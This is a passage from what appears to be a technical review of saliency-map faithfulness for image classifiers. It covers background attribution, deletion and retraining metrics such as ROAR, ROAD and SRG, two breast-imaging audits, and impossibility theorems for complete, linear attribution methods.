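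Attribution can also land on regions that the network can't use at all. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a CNN on ImageNet after cutting the connections from the lower part of its last feature maps. The bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24 percent of the picture, could not affect the output. They then made 200 pictures with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the invisible part. To measure the activity in the invisible part, they divided the size of the map there by its size over the whole picture, using the square root of the summed squares:

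| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |

A uniform map would score 49 percent by this measure, so the maps did favour the visible part, but a faithful map would score zero. Grad-CAM fails because it gives each feature map a single weight for all positions. If a feature map responds to fur and the network uses fur in the upper half, the animal in the lower half lights up as well. HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying each position by its own gradient:

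$$L^c_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

HiResCAM has the opposite fault in this test. Its maps were blank over the lower 61 percent of the picture, although the network could use more than half of that area.

However, this flaw can't explain Grad-CAM's results for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 averages its last feature maps over all positions, so the gradient is the same at every position and Grad-CAM is identical to HiResCAM. When Grad-CAM marks a cell over a black background in this network, the cell does add to the logit, perhaps because it draws on part of the object or because black is itself evidence. ResNet-50 lost 7.8 points of accuracy on black backgrounds, so they did affect the network, although Adhikari and colleagues describe them as carrying no information.

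The watermark experiments of Clark and colleagues better support the view that saliency maps do not show everything a model relies on, because attribution varied far more with the watermark's visibility than with its usefulness. When the watermark's position was fixed, its absence was as informative as its presence, yet the area where it would have been received no more than average attribution when it was missing.

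Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, approached the question from the other side. They penalised networks during training for attribution on the background, then checked whether the networks still depended on it. Their pictures of three dog breeds had a geometric shape in the background that indicated the breed. In the tests, the shape was either the usual one for the breed or one that belonged to another breed. The table gives F1 scores:

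| Training | Usual shape | Misleading shape |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.926 | 0.071 |
| Penalty on LRP maps | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Method based on Grad-CAM maps | 0.935 | 0.100 |

The network trained with the LRP penalty did not rely on the shapes and scored about as well as an ordinary network trained without the shapes (0.556). LRP maps therefore show background dependence well enough for training to remove it, at least when the cue is planted and conspicuous. The method based on Grad-CAM left the dependence almost intact. Training may have failed to remove the background from the maps, or it may have removed it without changing what the network used.

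### Or does the background change how the network processes the object?

A map can highlight the object correctly even when the background causes the error, because by the late layers the features at the object's position have absorbed information from the surroundings. Mucsányi and colleagues say that maps of this kind assume that a cell in the last layer represents the pixels beneath it, which they call a huge leap of trust, although CNNs do keep much of their information in place. If a lake in the background weakens the sofa features or adds lake features to the same cells, Grad-CAM will mark the sofa. The map will then accurately locate the late-layer features but mislead readers about which pixels influenced them.

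In Meivar and Avidan's retrieval tests, greying out the surroundings changed the features inside the object's outline, which is direct evidence that the background affects how a network processes the object. This could be checked for ResNet-50 by comparing each cell's contribution to the logit before and after swapping the backgrounds of ImageNet-9 images. If the contributions from the object's cells fall, the new background has changed how the network processes the object.

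### Or do the two numbers measure different things?

The share describes how one class's score divides between regions, while accuracy depends on whether that score beats all the others. The following invented example, for a duck on a lake, shows how the share can stay fixed as the network comes close to an error:

| Scene | "Duck" logit from object | "Duck" logit from background | "Canoe" logit | Background's share | Lead of "duck" |
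|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 4 | 5 | 40% | 5 |
| New scene weakens all the duck evidence | 3.6 | 2.4 | 5 | 40% | 1 |
| New scene adds evidence for "canoe" | 6 | 4 | 9 | 40% | 1 |

The measure does not show the change in the second row because it divides by the total. Reporting the unnormalised scores would show this change. The measure also does not show the change in the third row, because it leaves out the rival class. A map of the difference between the two logits would show that change.

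These explanations can all be true at once, and the published averages aren't enough to tell them apart. Because of the mismatch between share and accuracy, the share can't be used as a substitute for a background swap. But the mismatch doesn't prove that the maps are unfaithful, since a perfectly accurate breakdown of the logit could also produce it.

The maps' low resolution adds further uncertainty. ResNet-50's last grid has 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. An object 112 pixels square in the middle of the picture touches 25 cells, which together cover 160 by 160 pixels. If all the attribution were spread evenly over these cells, 51 percent of it would fall outside the object. Some of the attribution to black backgrounds is probably spillover of this kind.

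### Adding noise to the object or the background

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, measured dependence without a map. They used RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes with outlines of the objects. They added random noise to the object alone or to the background alone, at seven strengths, and recorded the accuracy in each case. Their measure is relative foreground sensitivity:

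$$\text{RFS}=\frac{a_{\text{bg}}-a_{\text{fg}}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

where $a_{\text{bg}}$ is the accuracy with noise in the background, $a_{\text{fg}}$ the accuracy with noise on the object, and $\bar a$ their average. If a network scores 80 percent with a noisy background and 60 percent with a noisy object, the average is 70 percent and the RFS is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average, so networks with different overall resistance to noise can share one scale. A negative value means that noise in the background does more harm.

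Most networks were more sensitive to the object than to the background, but their RFS values differed widely. ResNets trained to resist small malicious changes had the lowest RFS, well below ordinary ResNets. Among vision transformers, DeiT scored much lower than the standard ViT. Adding the same amount of noise to every pixel could bias the measure against larger regions, but the results were similar when the researchers adjusted for area.

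Moayeri and colleagues then compared these RFS values with Grad-CAM maps. The overlap between the brightest part of the map and the object was similar across the networks, despite the large differences in RFS. Choosing a network by its Grad-CAM maps would therefore have missed the differences that the noise revealed. The maps were more useful for comparing classes and pictures. When the researchers sorted the pictures by how little the maps highlighted the object relative to the background, they found water highlighted for ships, and branches and bird feeders for birds.

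Noise can disrupt the processing of nearby regions and may not remove the information it covers. A further test instead used greyed-out backgrounds and retrained only the last layer on these images. The transformers' features were still good enough for high accuracy, but the ResNets' features were not, even though the objects were unchanged. An unusual background therefore seems to alter a ResNet's features of the object, so a saliency map could highlight the right object even when the background causes the error.

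### Sorting CLIP's errors by cause

The largest recent benchmark combines changed pictures with maps. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) introduced a method for CLIP that removes whole regions instead of scoring pixels:

1. Sort the image patches into groups with similar internal features, such as water or feathers.
2. Block the model's attention to one group in every layer, so that nothing has to fill the gap.
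3. Record how far the similarity $s$ between the picture and the class name falls, and repeat this for each group.

If $s_k$ is the similarity without group $k$, the group's weight in the map is

$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}$$

They made this map for the predicted class in each misclassified picture and called the error background-driven if the map overlapped more with the background than with the object. By this standard, the background caused 9.1 percent of CLIP's errors on ImageNet. Confusion between similar classes, such as chimpanzees and siamangs, accounted for 46.6 percent.

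Agarwal and colleagues applied the same analysis to CounterAnimals, a benchmark with an easy set of animal photographs and a hard set meant to have unusual backgrounds. CLIP misclassified 32.1 percent of the easy set and 46.6 percent of the hard one. The share of errors driven by the background was almost the same, at 6.2 and 7.3 percent. Per 100 pictures, background-driven errors rose from 2.0 to 3.4, which accounts for 1.4 of the 14.5 additional errors. They conclude that a drop in accuracy is a poor measure of background reliance, because poses, viewpoints and similar species also differ between the sets.

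Their own dataset, COVAR, controls these factors better. An image editing model placed objects from 33 classes in 20 kinds of scene to make 33,000 pictures. CLIP's accuracy on them was 23.8 points lower than on the original photographs, but only 15.6 percent of its errors counted as background-driven. Since CLIP misclassified 47.8 percent of the pictures, background-driven errors occurred in 7.5 percent of them, less than a third of the drop. Either the editing model damaged the objects, or the new backgrounds caused many errors for which the saliency map still highlighted the object. The second possibility would be the sofa problem on a large scale, and it makes the low percentages on ImageNet and CounterAnimals less reassuring.

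In this benchmark, shrinking the objects raised the background-driven share of the same CLIP model's errors from 15.6 to 33.9 percent and lowered its accuracy from 52.2 to 25.0 percent. Across all 18 versions of CLIP and similar models, the share with shrunken objects was between 28 and 51 percent. Adhikari and colleagues found no such effect of object size, but they compared different photographs and averaged over all of them, while Agarwal and colleagues shrank the same objects and looked at errors. Some of the increase may be geometric, because a highlighted region of a given size extends further beyond a small object.

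### Is attribution to the background a fault?

Researchers often treat attribution inside the object as a mark of quality. *READ* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for video, reports the share of attribution inside the object's box as one of its scores. *Saliency-R1* (2026) rewards a vision-language model during training for keeping its attribution inside a marked box. The share inside the box rose from 19 to 30 percent, and the model did slightly better on question-answering benchmarks than one trained without this reward.

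Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption behind such scores in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*. They rendered images of 82 German traffic signs. Some datasets showed each sign in its likely surroundings (a wildlife warning in the countryside, for example), and others showed it in random surroundings. The researchers trained three CNNs on each dataset, then used Kernel SHAP (which estimates Shapley values by sampling) and Grad-CAM to measure the share of positive attribution that fell on the sign.

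Networks trained with likely surroundings usually placed more attribution on the background, as we would expect from faithful maps. With SHAP, the largest difference was 2.6 points, for ConvNeXt-Small, where 36.7 percent of the attribution fell outside the sign after training with likely surroundings and 34.1 percent after training with random ones. So about a third of the attribution fell on the background even when the background had carried no information about the sign.

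One legitimate reason for attribution outside the sign could be that recognising a sign's shape requires comparing its edge with what lies beyond it. When Sielemann and colleagues trained networks on signs of a single shape, the share of attribution on the sign rose by 3 to 8 points. These networks also distinguished only 25 classes instead of 82, so shape may not be the only cause. Finer SHAP maps showed less attribution on the signs overall, but the ranking of the shapes stayed the same.

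The choice of saliency method affected the results more than the training data did. For a ResNet-50 trained with random surroundings, SHAP placed 74 percent of the attribution on the sign and Grad-CAM placed 92 percent. For ConvNeXt-Small, SHAP placed 66 percent there and Grad-CAM 55 percent. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) likewise finds that, for the same vision transformer, some methods keep most of the attribution on the object while others spread it into the background. A fixed threshold for the share of attribution on the object therefore cannot separate healthy networks from faulty ones.

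Sielemann and colleagues conclude that attention to the background isn't inherently harmful, because networks trained on pictures with likely surroundings did better on test pictures with likely surroundings. The advantage was statistically significant but never more than about 0.04 points, since all the networks were at least 99 percent accurate. The same networks lost up to 0.08 points on pictures with random surroundings. The experiment is stronger evidence that a high background share can be harmless than that it is useful.

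The same reliance on background can lower accuracy in new scenes. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) describes networks that identify vehicles in radar images. From the background alone, they identified 75.6 percent of the vehicles in familiar scenes but 6.9 percent in new ones, where guessing would give 2.5 percent. Removing the background in the new scenes raised accuracy by 8 points, to 30.8 percent. A saliency map could at most have shown that the networks used the background, so images from new places were needed to show that this lowered accuracy there.

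## Deletion tests and two audits in breast imaging

Researchers can test saliency maps on pictures they have altered in a known way, by planting artefacts or swapping backgrounds. With an ordinary photograph or a mammogram, they often test the map directly, by removing the pixels it ranks highest and recording how the classifier's output changes. Two 2026 studies of breast imaging rely on tests of this kind, which have their own problems.

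### Deletion and insertion curves

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced two scores that researchers still use. Like Sundararajan and colleagues, they objected to judging maps by their overlap with the object, because a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road.

The deletion score takes three steps:

1. Rank the pixels by their attribution.
2. Remove them a few at a time, highest first, and record the confidence in the predicted class after each step.
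3. Plot the confidence against the share of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

If $h_n$ is the confidence after $n$ of $N$ equal steps, the area is

$$\text{area}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{h_{n-1}+h_n}{2}$$

In the deletion test, confidence should fall early if the map is faithful, so a smaller area under the confidence curve is better. The insertion score starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better.

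Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion and blur for insertion. Restoring an oval region on a plain canvas can make a classifier predict "balloon", and a blurred canvas reduces this risk because it has no sharp edges. Blur works poorly for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Neither fill is neutral, so the usual problem with masking affects both scores.

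### When either cue is enough

Zhou and colleagues point out that removal tests can go wrong when one cue can replace another. Take a classifier that recognises ducks from either the duck or the lake and becomes slightly more confident if there is sky. With 1 for a visible region and 0 for a removed one, its confidence is

$$f=0.9\,(d+l-dl)+0.1\,s$$

where $d$ is the duck, $l$ the lake and $s$ the sky. The picture also contains grass, which the classifier ignores. The Shapley values are 0.45 each for the duck and the lake, 0.1 for the sky and 0 for the grass. Here is the deletion test for a map with this ranking and for a wrong map that puts the sky first:

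| Order of removal | Start | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck, lake, sky, grass (correct) | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Sky, duck, lake, grass (wrong) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |

Removing the duck changes nothing because the lake is still there, so after one removal the wrong map looks better than the correct one. The correct map scores better over the full curve, but researchers often give extra weight to the first part, which covers the removal of the most salient pixels. Both breast imaging studies do this.

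### Retraining after removal

Confidence could also drop because the masked picture looks unlike the pictures the network was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to rule this out with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". In every training and test picture, they replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. They then trained a new network on the altered pictures and measured its accuracy, which should fall further when the map is better.

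The case for retraining is strong. Replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet pictures cut the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 76.7 to 0.5 percent. A network retrained on such pictures reached 63.5 percent, so most of the original drop came from the unfamiliar input and not from missing information.

With retraining, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking, and often did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine maps of several noisy copies of a picture, did far better than random.

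But retraining makes the problem of redundant cues worse. Suppose a classifier recognises ducks only by the water, and the map correctly marks the water. If we remove the water from every training picture, a new network can learn to recognise the ducks themselves. Accuracy stays high, and the correct map appears to have failed. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection in general terms. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, so they measure it at several levels of removal to catch a sudden drop. Measuring at several levels doesn't help if the original classifier ignored one of the cues, because a correct map would rank that cue low.

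Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, give another reason why saliency methods do poorly on ROAR. A pixel on the object can get a negative score if it raises the logits of rival classes more than that of the right class. ROAR removes the highest positive scores first, so these pixels stay in the image and the new network learns from them. In one test of integrated gradients, networks retrained on the top-ranked tenth of the pixels were over 20 percent more accurate than those retrained on the bottom-ranked tenth, so the ranking did contain useful information. Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the top pixels instead of removing them, although Hooker and colleagues had tried this and found that it hardly separated the methods.

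### Filling the gaps from neighbouring pixels

ROAR also leaks class information through the shape of the removed area. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, and it classified almost 80 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 85 percent for a network trained on the full pictures.

Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the gaps harder to see. It estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

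$$x_{i,j}=\tfrac16\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours})+\tfrac1{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If some neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise, so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their exact averages.

The new fill made the results more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most relevant pixels first and once by removing the least relevant first. The two rankings had no correlation when a fixed colour replaced the removed pixels, but a correlation of about 0.6 with ROAD's fill. Retraining also changed the rankings little, so they dropped it, which cut the computing time to under 1 percent of ROAR's.

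Both tests can easily give misleading results, however. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred saliency maps before testing them. Blurring a map can't add information about the network, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and in 78 of 81 with ROAD, probably because a blurred map removes whole blocks of the picture. On a set of bird photographs, a retrained network was still 71 percent accurate after losing a random half of the pixels, but only 28 percent accurate after losing a random rectangle of the same size. Coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's may therefore have an advantage in these tests that is unrelated to faithfulness.

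### The symmetric relevance gain

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, traced much of the remaining disagreement to the curve for a random ranking. Call the area under this curve $R$. If the fill quickly destroys the classifier's confidence, $R$ is small. A good map then has little room to do better by removing the most relevant pixels first, since it can gain at most $R$. It has much more room when the least relevant pixels go first, where it can gain up to $1-R$. The symmetric relevance gain (SRG) adds the two gains, and $R$ cancels out:

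$$\text{SRG}=\text{area}_{\text{least relevant first}}-\text{area}_{\text{most relevant first}}$$

A random map has an average SRG score of zero. Blücher and colleagues ranked the same attribution methods under 40 combinations of fill method, patch count and network. Removing the most relevant pixels first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least relevant first produced 23. SRG produced only 7, which differed mainly in the order of the weaker methods.

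A consistent ranking can still be wrong, since all 40 set-ups could share a bias, such as one towards blurred maps. SRG is more useful for checking whether a map does better than chance.

### Seven methods on breast MRI

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined how such choices affect the results for a medical classifier. They used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant", and held out 116 for testing. The model, a vision transformer, processes a scan slice by slice and then combines the slices. It classified 57 percent of the test scans correctly and had an AUC of 0.81 for malignant cases.

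They compared seven attribution methods. Two of them, last-layer attention and attention rollout, use only the attention weights, so they produce the same map for every class. The other five (Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, Grad-SAM, GMAR and gradient attention rollout) also use gradients and produce a map for a particular class.

The researchers removed patches by making them black, making them white, giving them the scan's lowest intensity, or blocking the model's attention to them. Blocking attention avoids the need for a fill. These are the deletion scores for some of the methods, where lower is better:

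| Ranking | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scored about the same as a random ranking. The scores are averages over three classes, so a model that got no information from its input would score about 0.33. The black patches were far darker than anything in the scans and probably disrupted the model almost immediately. When attention was blocked instead, the methods' scores were clearly different from those of a random ranking.

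Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the methods depends on the fill. The evidence is weak for Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, at the top of the table, because their confidence intervals overlap in every column. It is stronger for HiResCAM, which was no better than random with black patches but clearly better than random with attention blocked.

To compare all seven methods fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient-based maps over the three classes. With attention blocked, Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random score of 0.512, while Grad-SAM's hardly changed. They conclude that class-specific methods get part of their advantage from information about the class. But the averaged maps also used absolute gradients, which mix evidence for and against a class, so averaging may not explain the whole change.

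A related choice is whether to track confidence in the predicted class or the true class. Poolpol and colleagues note that results are known to be sensitive to this choice, but they didn't test it. It could matter a good deal here, because the two classes differ in 43 percent of the test scans.

They mention patch size in the same way. Blücher and colleagues did vary it, using photographs, and found that simple fills disrupted the network less when the patches were large, whereas inpainting worked better with small ones. The number of patches predicted how far a ranking differed from the most common ranking at least as well as the choice of fill did. A deletion score measured with one patch size may therefore not hold for another.

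### Why small lesions need a chance level

Jaheen (2026) asked in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* whether saliency maps locate cancers less well in some patients than in others. Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many lesions do, so it can hide them. If the maps are also worse in dense breasts, the patients whose images are hardest to read get the least reliable explanations.

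The audit used 1,345 mammogram views with malignant lesions, 632 of them views of dense breasts, from 751 patients. A radiologist had outlined every lesion. Jaheen trained three CNNs to tell malignant lesions from benign ones and made Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion maps for each view, always with a classifier not trained on that patient's data.

The median lesion covers only 1.3 percent of the breast's pixels, which makes the usual overlap scores hard to interpret. If 5 percent of a map's attribution falls on a lesion of that size, the lesion gets about four times as much attribution per pixel as the rest of the breast, even though the score looks low. If the lesion covers 10 percent of the breast, the same score means that it gets less than half as much per pixel as the rest.

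Jaheen therefore compares the attribution per pixel inside and outside the lesion:

$$\lambda=\log_2\frac{E/|M|}{(1-E)/|B\setminus M|}$$

Here $E$ is the lesion's share of the positive attribution, $|M|$ is the number of lesion pixels and $|B\setminus M|$ is the number of other breast pixels. A uniform map scores 0 whatever the lesion's size, and each additional bit doubles the ratio. In the two examples above, the scores are 2 bits and about −1.1 bits. (The audit mixes 1 percent of a uniform map into each map, so that the score stays finite when the lesion gets nothing.)

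The second score is the pointing game, in which a saliency map scores a hit if its brightest point lies within 5 mm of the lesion. The chance level is the share of the breast within that distance.

### Dense breasts and other breasts

Grad-CAM's brightest point hit 44 percent of the lesions in dense breasts and 58 percent of those in other breasts. Chance doesn't explain the difference, since a random point would hit slightly more often in dense breasts. The table shows all the gaps as the value for dense breasts minus the value for others:

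| Method | $\lambda$, unadjusted | $\lambda$, adjusted | Hits per 100 cancers, unadjusted | Hits per 100 cancers, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 bits | −0.15 bits | −14.1 | −7.6 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.62 bits | +0.10 bits | −10.4 | −3.7 |
| Occlusion | −1.27 bits | −0.56 bits | −12.7 | −6.8 |

The adjustment allows for differences between cases, such as lesion size and type. Calcifications, clusters of tiny calcium specks, made up 59 percent of the lesions in dense breasts and 32 percent in other breasts. The maps scored 1.81 bits lower on calcifications than on solid masses, and this accounts for most of the change in $\lambda$.

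Only occlusion kept a statistically significant gap in the main test, and most of that gap came from one of the three networks. Jaheen fitted the data better by letting the effect of case differences vary between attribution methods, and all three gaps were then about −0.2 bits, none of them significant. The remaining gaps in hits weren't significant either after correction for the number of tests.

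The adjusted gap may not be the fairer one, and patients receive the unadjusted maps in any case. Density can affect which lesions radiologists find, so adjusting for lesion type may remove part of a real effect of density. With adjustment only for view, breast size and a marker of the scanner or site, Grad-CAM's gap was −0.51 bits.

### Is the image, the map or the classifier responsible?

Jaheen used several controls to find out where the unadjusted gaps came from. The first was a contrast filter that uses no classifier and subtracts a heavily blurred copy of the mammogram from a lightly blurred one, leaving small bright spots that stand out from their surroundings. The filter's output scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so lesions there are harder to see in the image itself. All three attribution methods had larger gaps than the filter, but after correction for multiple tests, the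 difference from the filter was significant only for occlusion.

The second control replaces the learned weights with random ones. Grad-CAM maps of the randomized networks showed no density gap, and neither did integrated gradients maps for the one architecture tested. The gap therefore depends on what the networks learned.

The third control tests whether the classifier uses the lesion at all. Jaheen used the surrounding tissue to fill in the lesion and a 5 mm margin, and recorded how far the malignancy logit fell. He then filled in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast and subtracted the average fall they produced. A positive difference means the classifier relies on the lesion more than on other tissue. The difference was 0.34 logits lower in dense breasts, or 0.24 after adjustment.

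Some maps that miss the lesion in dense breasts may therefore be faithful, because the classifier relied less on the lesion. But the tissue around a lesion in a dense breast is often white too, so filling in the lesion may change the image less. This could account for some of the lower measured reliance and some of the gap in the occlusion maps, which blur each region instead of removing it.

The audit also measured faithfulness with SRG, using ROAD's fill and removing between 1 and 20 percent of the breast's pixels. SRG was positive in 94 to 99 percent of views. Twenty percent is far more than a typical lesion covers, so the range is wide enough to test whether the classifier relies on the lesion, but it may be too narrow if the classifier can also get the answer from a large area of other tissue. In the duck example, the correct map has an SRG of zero after one removal, while the wrong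 map has a positive SRG.

### What a clinician could conclude

A positive SRG means that the pixels the map ranks highest affect the classifier's score more than those it ranks lowest. Nearly all of the Grad-CAM maps met this modest standard, yet their brightest point missed the lesion in about half of the views. A clinician therefore can't assume that the brightest point is the cancer, even if the map is faithful in this sense.

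If the map highlights a suspicious mass, and filling in the mass lowers the malignancy score more than filling in other tissue does, the clinician can conclude that the score depends partly on the mass or its immediate surroundings. The tests don't show which property of the mass matters, or whether the classifier is right, since it can rely just as heavily on a benign lesion that it mistakes for cancer.

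A dark area on the map is not evidence that the tissue there is healthy. The audit scored only positive attribution. Every view contained a lesion that a radiologist had already found, so the audit provides no evidence about cancers that dense tissue hides completely.

Deletion tests may be most useful when the map and the radiologist disagree. If the map doesn't highlight a visible lesion, either the map is wrong or the classifier is making little use of the lesion. Filling in the lesion helps to show which is the case. If the score hardly changes, the clinician has a reason to give the score less weight when judging that lesion.

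## Proofs of what attribution scores cannot show

Reading the answer from a saliency map would be easier than filling in the lesion and rerunning the classifier for every picture. Experiments have found many maps that give the wrong answer, but they can't show that a better method would fail too. Two mathematical results show this for particular questions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) is about what a feature's score reveals about one network. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) is about whether one ranking of features can hold for many networks.

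### Completeness and linearity

The 2022 theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the picture and the average output for the baseline:

$$\sum_j\phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb E_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$, and $\mu$ is the distribution of baseline pictures, which may be a single black picture. Linearity requires that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

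SHAP is complete and linear, and so is integrated gradients under mild smoothness conditions. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME lack at least one of these properties. Many users consider methods with both properties more reliable.

When a model has only one feature, completeness alone determines that feature's score. The score equals the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, however the function behaves between those two points.

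### Three functions with the same score

Let $t$ be the brightness of a patch of lake on some arbitrary scale, with a baseline of 0 and a value of 2 in the picture. Here are three possible functions for the "duck" logit, each of which is a tiny ReLU network:

| Function | $t=0$ | $t=1$ | $t=1.5$ | $t=2$ | $t=2.5$ | Slope at 2 | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising: $\mathrm{ReLU}(t-1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | +1 | 1 |
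| Falling: $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-1)$ | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Flat: $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(t-1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For the falling function, the slope is 2 over the first half of the path from the baseline and −1 over the second half, so the score is $2\times(\tfrac12\cdot2-\tfrac12\cdot1)=1$.

The score correctly shows that the output is 1 higher at $t=2$ than at the baseline. It doesn't show whether making the lake slightly brighter would raise the logit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The gradient does show this, but in the flat case it is zero even though removing the patch would change the output. Sundararajan and colleagues used this flat curve to argue against the gradient.

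A feature with a score of zero can still affect a model's output. For example, a function that rises to 1 at $t=1$ and returns to 0 at $t=2$ gets a score of zero at $t=2$, although its slope there is −1. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

### Why a test on the score is no better than guessing

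Suppose a user sees the score of 1 and must say whether the logit rises or falls near $t=2$. The user can follow any rule, including tossing a coin. Let $q$ be the probability that the rule says "falling" when the score is 1. Both functions have the same score, so $q$ is the same for both. The user is right with probability $1-q$ about the rising function and $q$ about the falling one. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they would if the user ignored the score.

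Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens for any input, any feature and any pair of local behaviours, under two conditions:

- The baseline must sometimes lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
- The class of possible models must be rich enough to include functions that behave as required inside the neighbourhood and consist of straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

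The proof leaves the function alone inside the neighbourhood and tilts a straight piece outside it, which changes the output at the baseline. With the right tilt, the feature gets any score the prover wants. So for every complete and linear method and every rule that uses only the scores,

$$P_{\text{rising}}+P_{\text{falling}}\le 1$$

where $P_{\text{rising}}$ is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models in the class that rise near the input, and $P_{\text{falling}}$ is the same for those that fall. They also prove a version for groups of features, so a lake made up of many pixels is no exception.

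Because these are the lowest probabilities, the theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every model in the class. It doesn't imply that the scores are misleading for half of the networks people train in practice.

The first condition also leaves out some questions. If a user asks what happens when the lake patch is set to its baseline value, the one-feature score gives the exact answer. With two features, the score no longer answers that question, because integrated gradients gives the lake ½ whether the toy network needs both the duck and the lake or accepts either.

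### Are trained networks better behaved?

The usual objection to an impossibility theorem is that its counterexamples are unnatural. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that training might produce networks for which attribution scores are more informative, and test this in two ways.

They first average over very simple models, $f(x)=ax^n-x$, where $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution. At $x=1$, with the baselines they consider, a complete and linear score has the opposite sign to the slope for 25 to 50 percent of the models. For example, with $n=2$ and a baseline with mean 0 and mean square 0.75, the score is $0.25a-1$ and the slope is $2a-1$. Their signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and 4, which is true for 31 percent of the models.

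They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of which contained small images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the direction and size of the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables of numbers, but on images all five methods were close to guessing.

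The image result is weaker evidence about backgrounds than it seems, because each feature was a single pixel. People read saliency maps by region, and a map could be useless for predicting the effect of one pixel but still show correctly that the lake matters.

There is also a theoretical reason why some networks could be easier to explain. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider smooth models and methods that are complete and linear and give zero to any feature that never affects the output. They show that the scores are then close to the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline $x'$:

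$$\phi=\nabla f(x)\odot(x-x')+\text{remainder},\qquad \lVert\text{remainder}\rVert\le\tfrac12\,L\,d\,M$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature, $d$ is the number of features, $M$ is the model's greatest curvature, and $L$ limits how much the scores can change when the model changes. If the model is nearly linear, the remainder is small and the sign of a score reveals the slope. The three functions above have the same score because at least two of them bend on the way from the baseline. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so the bound is useful only for a network with almost no curvature.

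### Equally accurate networks that use different features

Caraker and colleagues ask for a ranking of features with three properties:

- **Faithful.** It puts one feature above another whenever the model's own attribution scores do. (This is agreement with the scores, and the scores themselves may or may not report what the model uses.)
- **Stable.** It stays the same when someone retrains the model.
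- **Complete.** It decides every pair of features, without ties. This has nothing to do with scores adding up.

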